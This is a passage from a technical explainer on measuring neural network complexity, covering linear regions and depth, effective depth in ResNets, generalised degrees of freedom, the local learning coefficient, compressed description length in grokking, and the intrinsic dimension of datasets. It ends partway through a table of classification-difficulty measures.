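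C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. With 14 units and two inputs, the maximum is 1 + 14 + 91 = 106.

A deeper network can reach more regions by folding its input. For example, two ReLU units are enough to compute max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1), with the next layer's weights doing the subtraction. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. The next layer therefore receives the same value for points equally far from x = 1, such as 0.5 and 1.5, as if the interval were folded at its midpoint. Any bend that the layer adds in one half also appears in the other, as a mirror image.

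A network with two inputs, three hidden layers of 4 units and one output can divide the input plane into 176 regions. The first layer uses two units per input to fold the plane once in each direction, which stacks four squares on top of one another. The second layer folds the stack again in both directions, making 16 smaller squares. The four units of the third layer draw four lines across the stack and cut each square into 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 pieces. The unfolded plane therefore has 16 × 11 = 176 regions.

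Montúfar and colleagues prove this for any ReLU network with L hidden layers whose widths n₁, …, n_L are all at least the number of inputs n₀. The maximum number of regions is at least

⌊n₁/n₀⌋^(n₀) × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/n₀⌋^(n₀) × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, n₀)]

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The final bracket uses the width of the last hidden layer. In the version that Hu and colleagues print, each term of the bracket uses the width of a different layer, which appears to be a misprint. The two versions happen to agree when all the hidden layers have 4 units. If the widths are 4, 4 and 10, the original formula gives 16 × 56 = 896, while the survey's still gives 176.

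The network with three hidden layers of 4 units has 12 + 20 + 20 + 5 = 57 parameters. A network with two inputs, one hidden layer of 14 units and one output also has 42 + 15 = 57. The deep network can reach at least 176 regions with its 12 hidden units, while the shallow one can reach at most 106 with 14. The table extends the comparison to other depths.

| Hidden layers of 4 units | Parameters | Regions the deep network can reach | Units in a one-layer network with equal parameters | Most regions it can have |
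|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | at least 44 | 9 | 46 |
| 3 | 57 | at least 176 | 14 | 106 |
| 4 | 77 | at least 704 | 19 | 191 |
| 5 | 97 | at least 2,816 | 24 | 301 |

With two hidden layers, the lower bound for the deep network does not establish any advantage for depth. Each additional layer quadruples this bound, while the shallow network's maximum grows roughly as the square of its width. Four new lines can cut any existing region into at most 11 pieces, so three layers can produce at most 11³ = 1,331 regions. The true maximum for the 57-parameter network is therefore between 176 and 1,331.

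Both networks have 57 parameters. The deep one reaches 176 regions by repeating one pattern of 11 pieces in 16 mirrored copies, so it cannot shape each region freely. Montúfar and colleagues write that functions of this kind have "an intrinsic rigidity". The theorem establishes that a deep network can compute some functions with the stated number of regions. Hu and colleagues describe it as a stronger result, that a deep network can approximate any piecewise linear function with that many regions.

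The bound also requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the input, which rules out the 784-100-10 network. It applies to the best possible setting of the weights, and a trained network need not come near that maximum. Montúfar and colleagues show that small changes to the weights do not destroy any regions, so the settings that reach 176 are not isolated points, but they note that such settings may be very rare. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) summarises work by Hanin and Rolnick, who studied the average number of regions instead of the maximum.

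Comparisons of depth also depend on what is held equal. Montúfar and colleagues trained two small classifiers with 20 hidden units each, and the one with two layers of 10 followed the boundary between the classes more closely than the one with a single layer. But with two inputs and one output, the two-layer network has 151 parameters and the single-layer network has 81.

Other theorems concern the functions a network can compute instead of the number of regions. Hu and colleagues review a result by Arora and colleagues for ReLU networks with one input and one output. Some functions that a network with six hidden layers of 4 units (24 in all) can compute require at least 2,047 units in a network with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, the theorem's minimum drops to 63, so most of the reduction in this bound comes from adding the second layer.

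Width can also be hard to replace. Lu and colleagues, also covered in the survey, proved that some wide, shallow networks compute functions that narrower networks cannot closely approximate unless they are much deeper. For example, with 12 inputs, a network of depth 3 and width 512 can compute a function that networks of depth 18 and width 64 cannot closely approximate if their weights stay within a fixed range. The narrow networks also have far fewer parameters, so the result is partly about overall size. Replacing depth was known to require an exponential increase in width in some cases, while replacing width was only known to require a polynomial increase in depth. But Hu and colleagues note that nobody had yet proved that a polynomial increase in depth is always enough, so in 2021 the theory did not establish that depth is more effective than width.

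### Effective depth

In a network with residual connections, a signal can pass through fewer layers than the network has. At each block, it can go through the layers or skip them, so a network with n blocks contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed treating a residual network as a collection of these paths. In a 110-layer network, they found that most of the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

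Fischer and Pitts (2026), in *The Effective Depth Paradox*, turn this idea into a measure that also covers other designs. They define nominal depth as the number of layers with weights along the longest path, and effective depth as the average length of all paths. A residual block with two layers has one path of length 2 and one of length 0, so its effective depth is 1. GoogLeNet, which runs several kinds of filter side by side, consists largely of modules with four branches of lengths 1, 2, 2 and 1, so each of these modules has an effective depth of 1.5. VGG networks have only one path, so their effective depth equals their nominal depth.

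For a whole ResNet, Fischer and Pitts take the effective depth to be the midpoint between the shortest path and the longest, which is 10 for ResNet-18, 18 for ResNet-34 and 26 for ResNet-50. This midpoint equals the average path length because every path has a counterpart that uses exactly the blocks it skips. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) gives the full distribution of path lengths. The number of paths through k of the n blocks is C(n, k), so most paths are of medium length.

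Fischer and Pitts report training four VGG networks, three ResNets and GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 with the same procedure, five times each. Going from 16 to 19 layers raised VGG's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, to 71.8%. Going from 34 to 50 layers raised ResNet's by 2.9 points, to 76.1%. ResNet-34 has about the same effective depth as VGG-19 and scored slightly higher, at 73.2%. From these results and measurements of the gradients, they conclude that how much a network benefits from being deeper depends on how its layers connect, not only on how many it has.

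These results cannot show that effective depth predicts accuracy better than nominal depth, and Fischer and Pitts do not claim this. Across the eight networks, accuracy correlates at 0.94 with nominal depth and 0.93 with effective depth. When Fischer and Pitts control for the other depth, the correlations are 0.78 and 0.74. By definition, the two depths are also equal for every VGG, and effective depth is half of nominal depth plus one for the three ResNets. Only differences between families can therefore show which depth predicts accuracy better, and the eight networks come from only three families.

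The accuracy figures need checking. Seven of the eight are within 0.6 points of those PyTorch lists for the same architectures on ImageNet, a different task with 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, for example, has 76.1% in the study and 76.13% in PyTorch's table. The VGG figures match PyTorch's figures for the versions without batch normalisation, a technique for stabilising training, although Fischer and Pitts say they applied it to every network. The parameter counts they report also fit 1,000-class networks better than ten-class ones. So many close matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, and until someone explains them, the study is weak evidence about depth and accuracy on CIFAR-10.

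The definition of effective depth assumes that all paths matter equally, though it does not depend on those accuracies. Fischer and Pitts tested this assumption by weighting each path by its share of the gradient, which lowered the effective depth of the ResNets and GoogLeNet by 12 to 17%. The error could be larger in deeper networks. For the 110-layer network that Veit and colleagues studied, the midpoint formula gives about 56 layers, but most of the gradient came from paths of 10 to 34 layers.

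Effective depth depends only on the architecture, so training does not change it. Despite its name, it is therefore not a form of effective complexity. It also does not account for width, and Fischer and Pitts have not extended it to attention.

### Do more parameters mean a less complete explanation?

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that explanations must leave out more as models grow. An explanation can usefully contain only as much information as people can take in without being overwhelmed. Anything short of a full list of the parameters and activations (the outputs of the units) omits some of what went into a prediction. If the number of parameters grows and the explanation cannot, the explanation moves further from the computation it describes.

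Suppose a person can absorb an explanation of 1,000 numbers. That is one number for every 80 parameters in the 784-100-10 network, every 11,700 in ResNet-18 and every 816 million in Muse Spark Open. Sarkar accepts that a better format, such as a picture instead of text, can convey more with less effort. But a switch in format raises the limit only once, and within any format each number still has to cover more parameters as models grow.

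A network with more parameters does not necessarily contain more information, because parameters can be redundant. For example, suppose we replace each hidden unit of the 784-100-10 network with two identical copies and halve the weights on their outputs. The new network has 159,010 parameters, almost twice as many as before, but computes exactly the same function. Any explanation of the original network's behaviour is equally accurate for the larger one, and an explanation of its inner workings only needs to add that each hidden unit has an identical copy.

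Sarkar mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large, randomly initialised network is likely to contain a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. If this is right, many of the large network's parameters are unnecessary for good performance. But an explanation of the smaller network may not be faithful to the large one, because two networks can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes, or reach the same answers in different ways.

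Sarkar also gives a reason to doubt that the lost detail always matters. Physicists can model the flow of a fluid without tracking its particles, and individual parameters may likewise be "at the wrong level of abstraction" for explaining a network. People also explain themselves quite well without describing their neurons. An employee who says that the bus was cancelled can leave out almost everything that happened in their brain and still answer the question, because what an explanation must include depends on what someone wants to know.

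The argument is stronger if it refers to effective complexity instead of the parameter count, because Suzuki and Wang's inequality then supports it. The parameter count still sets an upper limit on the complexity of the learned function. If each parameter of the 784-100-10 network takes 32 bits, its function can be completely described in at most about 2.5 million bits, plus a short description of the architecture. Adding parameters raises this limit but doesn't necessarily make the learned function more complex.

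## The optimisation process and the complexity of the trained network

Two networks with the same framework and size, trained on the same data, can compute functions of very different complexity. The difference comes from the optimisation process, which consists of the objective (the quantity that training lowers), the learning algorithm and the hyperparameters.

Suppose a ReLU network with one input learns from only two examples: input 0 has the label 0, and input 1 has the label 1. The function f(x) = x fits both exactly. So does x + b(x), where

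b(x) = max(0, x − 0.25) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.75)

The function b(x) is a bump that peaks at x = 0.5 and is zero up to 0.25 and from 0.75 onward. Adding it increases the number of linear regions from one to four, but the training loss is zero with or without it.

The random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so it can affect which of the two functions a network ends up computing. If the bump is present when the network first fits both examples, the loss and its gradient are zero, and further training leaves the bump in place. L2 regularisation changes the objective by adding the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The bump needs three extra units with nonzero weights, so the plain line now has the lower total loss, and training keeps shrinking the bump after the network fits the examples. This can take a long time if the penalty is weak,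 so the result also depends on how long the network is trained.

The size of the starting weights is another hyperparameter that affects complexity. Raghu and colleagues, whose work the survey by Hu and colleagues reviews, studied how the length of a path through the input space changes after each layer of a ReLU network with random weights. A longer path crosses more linear regions. Leaving aside a constant, the expected length grows by a factor of at least σ√m/√(m + 1) per layer, where m is the width and σ sets the spread of the starting weights. At width 100, this bound gives about 62-fold growth over six layers if σ is 2, but it does not guarantee any growth if σ is 1.

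Researchers have developed several ways to measure such differences.

### Piecewise linear approximation

*Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces the method of replacing curved activation functions with straight segments. The method takes a trained, fully connected network, its training data and a tolerance as input. The activation function can be the sigmoid or tanh, a similar S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

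Each unit starts with a single straight line, the tangent to its curve at zero. An algorithm then adds tangent lines where they reduce the error most, giving more weight to the parts of the curve that the training data reach often. If a unit's inputs stay close to zero, where tanh is almost straight, one line may be enough. A unit whose inputs range over the whole curve needs several. The algorithm stops once the approximation is within the tolerance, which was 0.1 in all the experiments. The score is then

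C = d × Σ_i log(Σ_j k_ij − m_i + 1)

where d is the number of inputs, m_i is the number of units in layer i, and k_ij is the number of straight pieces for unit j of that layer. A unit with k pieces has k − 1 bends, so the bracket is simply the number of bends in the layer plus one.

For example, a network might have two inputs and one hidden layer of three units, which need 1, 3 and 5 pieces. The layer then has 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 bends, and the score is 2 × log 7, or about 3.9. If no unit had a bend, the score would be zero, as it should be for a linear function.

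The score is the logarithm of an upper bound on the number of linear regions, and the bound can be loose. In the example, the bound is 7² = 49. But each unit's bends form parallel lines across the input plane, and two parallel lines crossed by four other parallel lines make only 3 × 5 = 15 regions.

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of regularisation by training a tanh network with hidden layers of 32, 128 and 16 units to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They trained it with no penalty, an L1 penalty or an L2 penalty, and counted the linear regions.

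| Training | Complexity score | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.17 | 45,772 |
| L2 penalty | 26.55 | 545 |
| L1 penalty | 25.78 | 382 |

The drop in the score looks modest because the score is a logarithm, but the L1 penalty cut the number of regions by a factor of 120. Two other methods, designed to limit the score directly, reduced the number of regions to 356 and 182. The score ranks all five networks in the same order as the region counts, which is encouraging, but five networks of one architecture on an easy task are a small test. On CIFAR-10, the score climbed steeply during training without a penalty, and both penalties slowed this rise.

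Another weakness of the score is that it partly depends on the network's size, not only on the function it learned. This could not show up in the crescents example because all five networks started from the same design. As with the 784-100-10 network, we can duplicate every unit in the small example and halve the outgoing weights without changing the function. But the layer then has 12 bends, so the score rises from 3.9 to 2 × log 13, or about 5.1. Multiplying by d also makes scores hard to compare between networks with different numbers of inputs.

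The method does not cover convolutional networks or transformers. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) proposes a related count, the "linear mapping number", meant for general networks with any activation function.

### Generalised degrees of freedom

Another approach is to measure how much a model's predictions change when the labels change. If we raise the label of one example slightly and refit the model, the prediction for that example will usually rise too. The generalised degrees of freedom (GDF) are the sum, over all examples, of the change in each prediction per unit change in its own label. In statistics, degrees of freedom are roughly the number of quantities a model can adjust to fit its data, and in ordinary linear regression the GDF equal the number of coefficients.

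A penalty lowers the sum of the sensitivities without removing any parameters. For a regression with one coefficient and a squared penalty of strength c, this sum is s/(s + c), where s is the sum of the squared inputs. If s is 10, a penalty of strength 10 lowers the degrees of freedom from 1 to 0.5. *Information criteria as statistical complexity measures for AI models* (Rahmouni, 2026) gives the general form of this calculation and uses it to distinguish "architectural complexity", which is fixed by the design, from "statistical complexity", the flexibility a fitted model uses.

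Zhou and Landsittel adapted GDF to networks that predict yes/no outcomes. A yes/no label cannot rise slightly, so they flip it. Their inputs are a labelled data set and a complete training procedure, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. Flip a random tenth of the labels and train the network again.
2. Repeat with labels not yet flipped, until every label has had its turn.
3. Go through the whole data set in this way 100 times.
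4. For each example, fit a straight line that relates the network's prediction to the label it had in training. The slope is that example's sensitivity.
5. Add up the slopes.

A slope of 1 means a prediction changes by as much as its label does, so a network that memorises all 200 labels of a data set has a GDF of 200. A model that predicts the average label for every example has a slope of 1/200 for each, and a GDF of 1.

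Zhou and Landsittel compared generalised degrees of freedom (GDF) with a parameter count based on cross-validation. To get this count, they trained the network on nine tenths of the data, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this with a different tenth until every example had been in the test set once. The count is the difference between the network's log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true labels) on examples when they are in the training set and when they are left out. For simple models and large samples, this difference approximates the number of parameters.

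The table shows their results for one architecture with four inputs, ten hidden units and 61 parameters. The 200 labels were random, so the network could learn only noise. Weight decay is the strength of the L2 penalty.

| Weight decay | GDF | Cross-validated count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.8 | 170.8 |
| 0.05 | 41.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.1 | 18.7 | 19.4 |

Changing one hyperparameter tenfold moves the generalised degrees of freedom (GDF) from well above the number of parameters to less than a third of that number. GDF can exceed the number of parameters because a network can adjust the shape of its nonlinear units to fit a flipped label, which a linear regression cannot do.

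The two measures agree under strong regularisation and diverge when the network overfits. Zhou and Landsittel also found this divergence on real data, when they predicted low birth weight in a sample of 189 births using networks with ten hidden units and a weight decay of 0.01. A network with the two best predictors had a GDF of 9.3 and a cross-validated count of 8.8. With all eight predictors, the GDF was 124.6 and the cross-validated count was 270.2. The cross-validated count can exceed the number of births because an overfitted network can give a probability near zero to the correct outcome for an example it has not seen, so the gap in log-likelihood has no upper limit.

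GDF also varied much less between repetitions. In the first row of the table, its standard error was 1.6, against 22.9 for the cross-validated count. Zhou and Landsittel conclude that GDF is the more robust measure. Their results support this for stability, but cannot show which measure is more accurate, because the true complexity of these networks is unknown.

The main obstacle to estimating GDF is the amount of computation. With 200 examples, a single estimate takes 1,000 training runs if a tenth of the labels are flipped at a time, and 20,000 if they are flipped one at a time. This is feasible for a network with 61 parameters but not for a large image or language model. GDF is also an average over many networks produced by the same procedure, so it describes that procedure on that data set and cannot show whether one network is simpler than another that differs only in its random seed.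 Seeds also add noise to comparisons, so when Zhou and Landsittel compared two ways of generating labels, they reset the seed before each fit to give both the same starting weights.

### The local learning coefficient

If a network is too large to retrain many times, researchers can change its weights instead of the labels. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low.

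It helps to picture the loss as the height of a landscape, with one horizontal direction for each parameter and the trained network at the bottom of a valley. Around it are other settings of the weights that are almost as good. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does this volume, and in the simplest case it does so as

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

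where c is a constant. (In other cases the formula has an extra power of −log ε.) The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A low value means that many settings remain good enough even under a strict tolerance, so it takes little information to pick one out. Each halving of ε requires about λ more bits.

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two valleys. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁²·w₂⁴, it is zero along both axes, and λ = 1/4. Dividing ε by 10,000 shrinks the area by a factor of 10,000 in the first valley but only by a factor of 10 in the second.

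If the loss rises quadratically in all d parameter directions, the learning coefficient λ is d/2, half the number of parameters. It can be much lower in neural networks, because many changes to the weights don't change the function the network computes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes simplicity in this theory as a smaller learning coefficient, "not fewer parameters".

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values of the coefficient λ for a network with 18 parameters. One solution has a λ of 7 and a loss of 0.069, while a better one has a λ of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. In these cases, λ is half the number of directions in which moving the weights changes the loss, so there are 14 such directions for the first solution and 17 for the second.

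The curvature at the bottom of a valley is easier to calculate than the learning coefficient, but it can miss differences in breadth, as Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) explain in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*. The losses w⁴ and w⁸, for example, both have zero curvature at w = 0, but their learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/8, and the valley of w⁸ is much broader close to the bottom.

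Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of parameters, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. Starting from the trained weights, they take many small steps. Each combines a gradient step on a random batch of data, a pull back towards the starting point and some random noise. They then compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

estimate of λ = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

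Here n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, n / log n is about 4,600, so an average rise of 0.1 in the loss gives an estimate of about 460. Each step takes roughly as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimates on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no activation functions, because theorists have worked out the exact coefficients for these networks. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters.

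They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, changing one setting of the learning algorithm at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all led to lower coefficients and higher test accuracy. A stronger L2 penalty also lowered the coefficient. The training loss fell to zero in most of these runs, so it did not distinguish the networks. This is good evidence that the learning algorithm affects effective complexity even when the objective, architecture and data stay the same, at least by this measure.

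The true learning coefficient of a ResNet-18 is unknown, unlike that of the deep linear networks, so Lau and colleagues rely only on comparisons between networks that share everything except the setting under study. These comparisons still depend on how well the sampling works. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampling has no theoretical guarantee of convergence. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for one small network, using sampling settings chosen by searching a five-by-five grid. The same settings gave 157 ± 57 for a network with a different activation function. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative, although the true coefficient is always positive.

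Estimates can also be negative when the network's weights are not at a minimum of the loss, because the sampling then finds nearby weights with a lower loss. This matters for studies of training, where most of the networks are only partly trained. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) applies the estimator throughout training, although the theory defines the coefficient only at local minima. It cites earlier work in which estimates made away from local minima were reliable.

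There is also a question about what the coefficient measures when the estimate is perfect. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

Let f₁ be the identity function, which returns its input, and let f₂ be a large table of random answers. f₁ is simpler by any ordinary standard, but its coefficient in this model is 1/2, while the table's is 1/16. The table's coefficient is lower because w⁸ is tiny when w is near 0, so many values of w give almost exactly the table. The coefficient therefore measures how much information it takes to reach a function within a particular model, and another architecture could give the same function a different value. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and suspect that the coefficient may depend less on the model in real networks, but they leave the question open.

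### Compressed description length

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description, does not rely on a particular architecture, but no algorithm can compute it in general. A compressed file and the program that unpacks it together form one description, so their combined size is an upper bound.

Compressing the weights of a trained network directly works badly, because most of the information in them is noise left over from the random initial weights and the random order of the examples. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) remove as much of this noise as possible before compressing the weights. In a web summary of the paper, they compare this to JPEG, which shrinks image files by discarding detail that people do not notice. They use the loss on the training data to determine which details of the weights can be discarded.

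Their method starts from the trained weights, the training data and a tolerance for changes in the loss. It simplifies the weights in two ways:

- It replaces a table of weights with the product of thinner tables, if this saves space. A layer with 128 inputs and 512 outputs has 65,536 weights. A version of rank 10 needs only about 6,400 numbers.
- It rounds all the numbers to multiples of a fixed step.

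A search procedure tries different ranks and rounding steps. If the loss changes by less than the tolerance, it compresses the result with the standard program bzip2. The complexity score is the size of the smallest compressed file. The files are 30 to 40 times smaller than with simpler methods.

DeMoss and colleagues used the score to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, so that 100 + 20 = 7. Each operation has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible equations. For addition and multiplication, they trained a single-layer network on a fifth of the equations.

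In an example from the web summary, a network with a little weight decay reached 100% training accuracy after a few hundred steps, but did not generalise until around step 100,000. Across the four operations in the paper, the complexity of the regularised networks rose while they memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks without regularisation also memorised the examples, but their complexity stayed high and they never generalised.

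This pattern is plausible given the size of a table of answers. Memorising the answers to the 2,554 training equations for addition, each a number between 0 and 112, takes about 17,400 bits. The rule "add, then subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" is far shorter and also covers the other 10,215 equations.

Here the length of training alone changes the network's complexity. Whether the run stops after memorisation or after generalisation, the network has the same parameter count and training accuracy, but its compressed size is very different. This also qualifies Hu and colleagues' finding that complexity rises during training. They used different tasks and a different measure, but a run that ends early may show the rise and miss a later fall.

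DeMoss and colleagues go further and suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. Their main evidence is that with regularisation, complexity falls at the same time as performance on new equations improves, and that neither happens without regularisation. This fits their explanation but does not show that lower complexity causes the improvement.

The score has to be quite precise to show the rise and fall. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the raw weights, the file size hardly changed during training. With rounding alone, the files were about twice as large as with the full method, and the rise and fall was no longer clear for addition and subtraction in networks with ordinary weight decay. A looser tolerance gives smaller files, but the rise and fall appeared at every tolerance they tried.

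Even the best files are too large to guarantee a network's accuracy on new data, which is one of their intended uses. DeMoss and colleagues use a guarantee that the test error is at most the training error plus roughly √(K/2n), where K is the complexity in bits and n is the number of training examples. This limit is informative only if it is below 100%, which with 2,554 examples requires K to be less than about 5,100 bits, or 640 bytes. All of their files were larger.

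The tolerance applies only to the average loss on the training data, so the simplified network could have nearly the same loss as the original and still behave differently on other inputs. The file would then describe a somewhat different function. The method describes the network itself, whereas *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies description length to explanations of networks.

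### Another meaning of "effective model complexity"

Nakkiran and colleagues use the term "effective model complexity" for something else. As the survey by Hu and colleagues reports, they define it as the largest number of training examples that a procedure can fit to near-zero error:

EMC = max{n : average training error on n random examples ≤ ε}

The procedure includes the architecture, the learning algorithm and the length of training, and the examples come from a particular distribution. The score applies to the procedure on that distribution, so a single trained network does not have one. For example, if a procedure can fit up to 10,000 photographs with correct labels but only 4,000 with random ones, its score is 10,000 for correctly labelled photographs and 4,000 for randomly labelled ones.

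Nakkiran and colleagues introduced this measure to explain double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger. They found that increasing the measure's value lowers test error when the value is well below or well above the number of training examples, but raises test error when the two are about equal.

The survey lists this measure under effective complexity, but it is closer to a measure of capacity that takes training into account. Training for longer normally lets a procedure fit at least as many examples as before, so the score of Nakkiran and colleagues should not fall as a network generalises during grokking, whereas the network's compressed size does. A study that reports "effective model complexity" therefore needs to state which definition it uses.

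### Cost, data and rescaled weights

| Measure | Main cost | How the data enter | Effect of rescaling weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear score | Repeated passes over the training data | They determine which parts of each curve need more pieces | Does not arise for sigmoid or tanh |
| Generalised degrees of freedom | Hundreds or thousands of training runs | The method changes the labels directly | None, for a given set of predictions |
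| Local learning coefficient | Many sampling steps, plus a search for good settings | They shape the loss around the trained weights | None in theory |
| Compressed description length | Repeated rounding, loss checks and compression | They determine how much detail can go | Can change the score |

The last column concerns a property of ReLU networks. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the network still computes the same function. The sum of the squared weights can change greatly, so it is a poor measure of the function's complexity. DeMoss and colleagues similarly point out that a network whose weights are all 10 is no more complex in any intuitive sense than one whose weights are all 1. Hu and colleagues note in their survey that the Fisher-Rao norm does not change under this rescaling.

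Sigmoid and tanh networks do not allow such rescaling, because multiplying the input of either function by 100 does not multiply its output by 100. GDF depends only on predictions, so rescaling a trained network this way does not change its GDF. Rescaling the starting weights could still lead training to a different function.

Lau and colleagues prove that the local learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Rescaling stretches the valley in some directions and squeezes it in others, which changes the constant c in the volume formula but not the exponent. They also report an experiment that confirms this for their estimates.

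The compressed size has no such protection against rescaling, because DeMoss and colleagues use one rounding step for the whole network. Suppose two layers have weights between −1 and 1, and both tolerate rounding to the nearest 0.1, so each weight has 21 possible values. If we multiply the first layer by 100 and divide the second by 100, the second layer needs a step of 0.001. The first layer's weights run from −100 to 100, and with the same step each has 200,001 possible values. The file grows although the function is unchanged. A separate step for each layer would fix this case, but not one where individual units are rescaled by different amounts.

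All four scores depend on the data as well as the network, and they have different units: the logarithm of a region count, a number of adjustable quantities, an exponent and a file size. They can't be converted into one another, and the model that mixes the identity function with a random table shows that two of them can rank the same functions in opposite orders. Rahmouni argues against any single complexity score because different kinds of model become complex in different ways, and recommends reporting a model's fit, complexity and remaining uncertainty separately.

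The computation these measures require limits which ones interpretability researchers can use, because they usually study networks much larger than most of those in these experiments. Only Lau and colleagues tested their measure on a standard image model and on transformer language models. Their estimates are most useful for comparing networks that differ in a single training setting. It is much less clear how to use them to compare a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50, as studies of model size do.

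## Data complexity: what the network was trained on

Hu and colleagues describe data complexity as a factor with three main components: dimensionality, distribution and information content. For photographs, dimensionality is the number of pixel values in each picture. The distribution describes which pictures and labels are common, which are rare and which occur together. Information content here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data.

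Complicated inputs do not always make a task difficult. Street photographs are complicated, but it is easy to tell whether one shows day or night and much harder to tell which city it shows. Researchers may also use another dataset after training to produce or test an explanation, and that dataset can affect the explanation but not the network. One attribution study moves from handwritten digits (MNIST) to photographs (CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet), which changes the inputs, the task and the test images at once.

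### The inputs

The simplest measures are the number of inputs and the number of classes. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), and both datasets have ten classes. These counts do not measure how similar the classes are or how many inputs are redundant. Replacing each pixel of a photograph with four copies of itself quadruples the number of inputs but adds no information.

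Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network needs more training images when the images are enlarged, in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell two dog breeds apart in computer-generated images, at sizes from 16 × 16 to 256 × 256 pixels. The largest images had 256 times as many pixels as the smallest, but the network needed about the same number of training images to reach a given test error.

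The intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe the data. Photographs of a clock with a single hand, all from the same position, have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the angle of the hand determines every pixel. To estimate it, one can count how many data points lie within a distance r of a given point. In d dimensions this count grows as r^d, so if doubling the distance quadruples the count, the dimension is 2. Pope and colleagues use a version based on the distances T₁, T₂, … from a point to its nearest neighbours:

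estimate at one point = (k − 1) / [log(T_k/T₁) + … + log(T_k/T_(k−1))]

They then average the reciprocals of these estimates over all points and invert the result. The researcher chooses k, the number of neighbours. The table gives their estimates for two values of k and the best test accuracy reported at the time. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Inputs | Classes | Intrinsic dimension, k = 3 | Intrinsic dimension, k = 20 | Best accuracy (%) |
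|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 7 | 13 | 99.84 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 99.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 11 | 23 | 93.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 13 | 26 | 99.37 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,000 | 26 | 43 | 88.55 |

The estimates are far smaller than the number of inputs. Changing k from 3 to 20 roughly doubles most of them but leaves these five datasets in the same order. CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower estimate than CIFAR-10, although it has ten times as many classes and networks do worse on it. The estimates don't reflect this because the estimator uses only the images, not their labels.

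To check the estimator, Pope and colleagues generated images from a program with ten adjustable numbers, and the estimate settled around 10. They also found that images with a higher intrinsic dimension needed more training examples to reach the same test error. Estimators have been less accurate in other tests. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN, a popular estimator that compares the distances to the two nearest neighbours, on 500 noisy points from spheres of known dimension. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of about 2 to 18. *eDCF* (Gupta, Nagarsekar and Shah, 2025) reports that, on noisy synthetic benchmarks, the kind of estimator Pope and colleagues use gave exactly the right dimension in 16.7% of cases, and TwoNN in 12.5%.

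Noise raises the estimates because it moves points in every direction. Strictly speaking, noisy data have as many dimensions as there are input variables, which is why *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) calls the problem partly ill-defined. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) adds that only the distribution has an intrinsic dimension, not the finite dataset drawn from it. The estimates are therefore safest for comparing datasets when the estimator and k are the same and the sample sizes are similar.

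### The task

*How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes 22 measures that researchers can calculate from a training set before training a network. Most use the labels. The table defines six of the measures for the two-class case.

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
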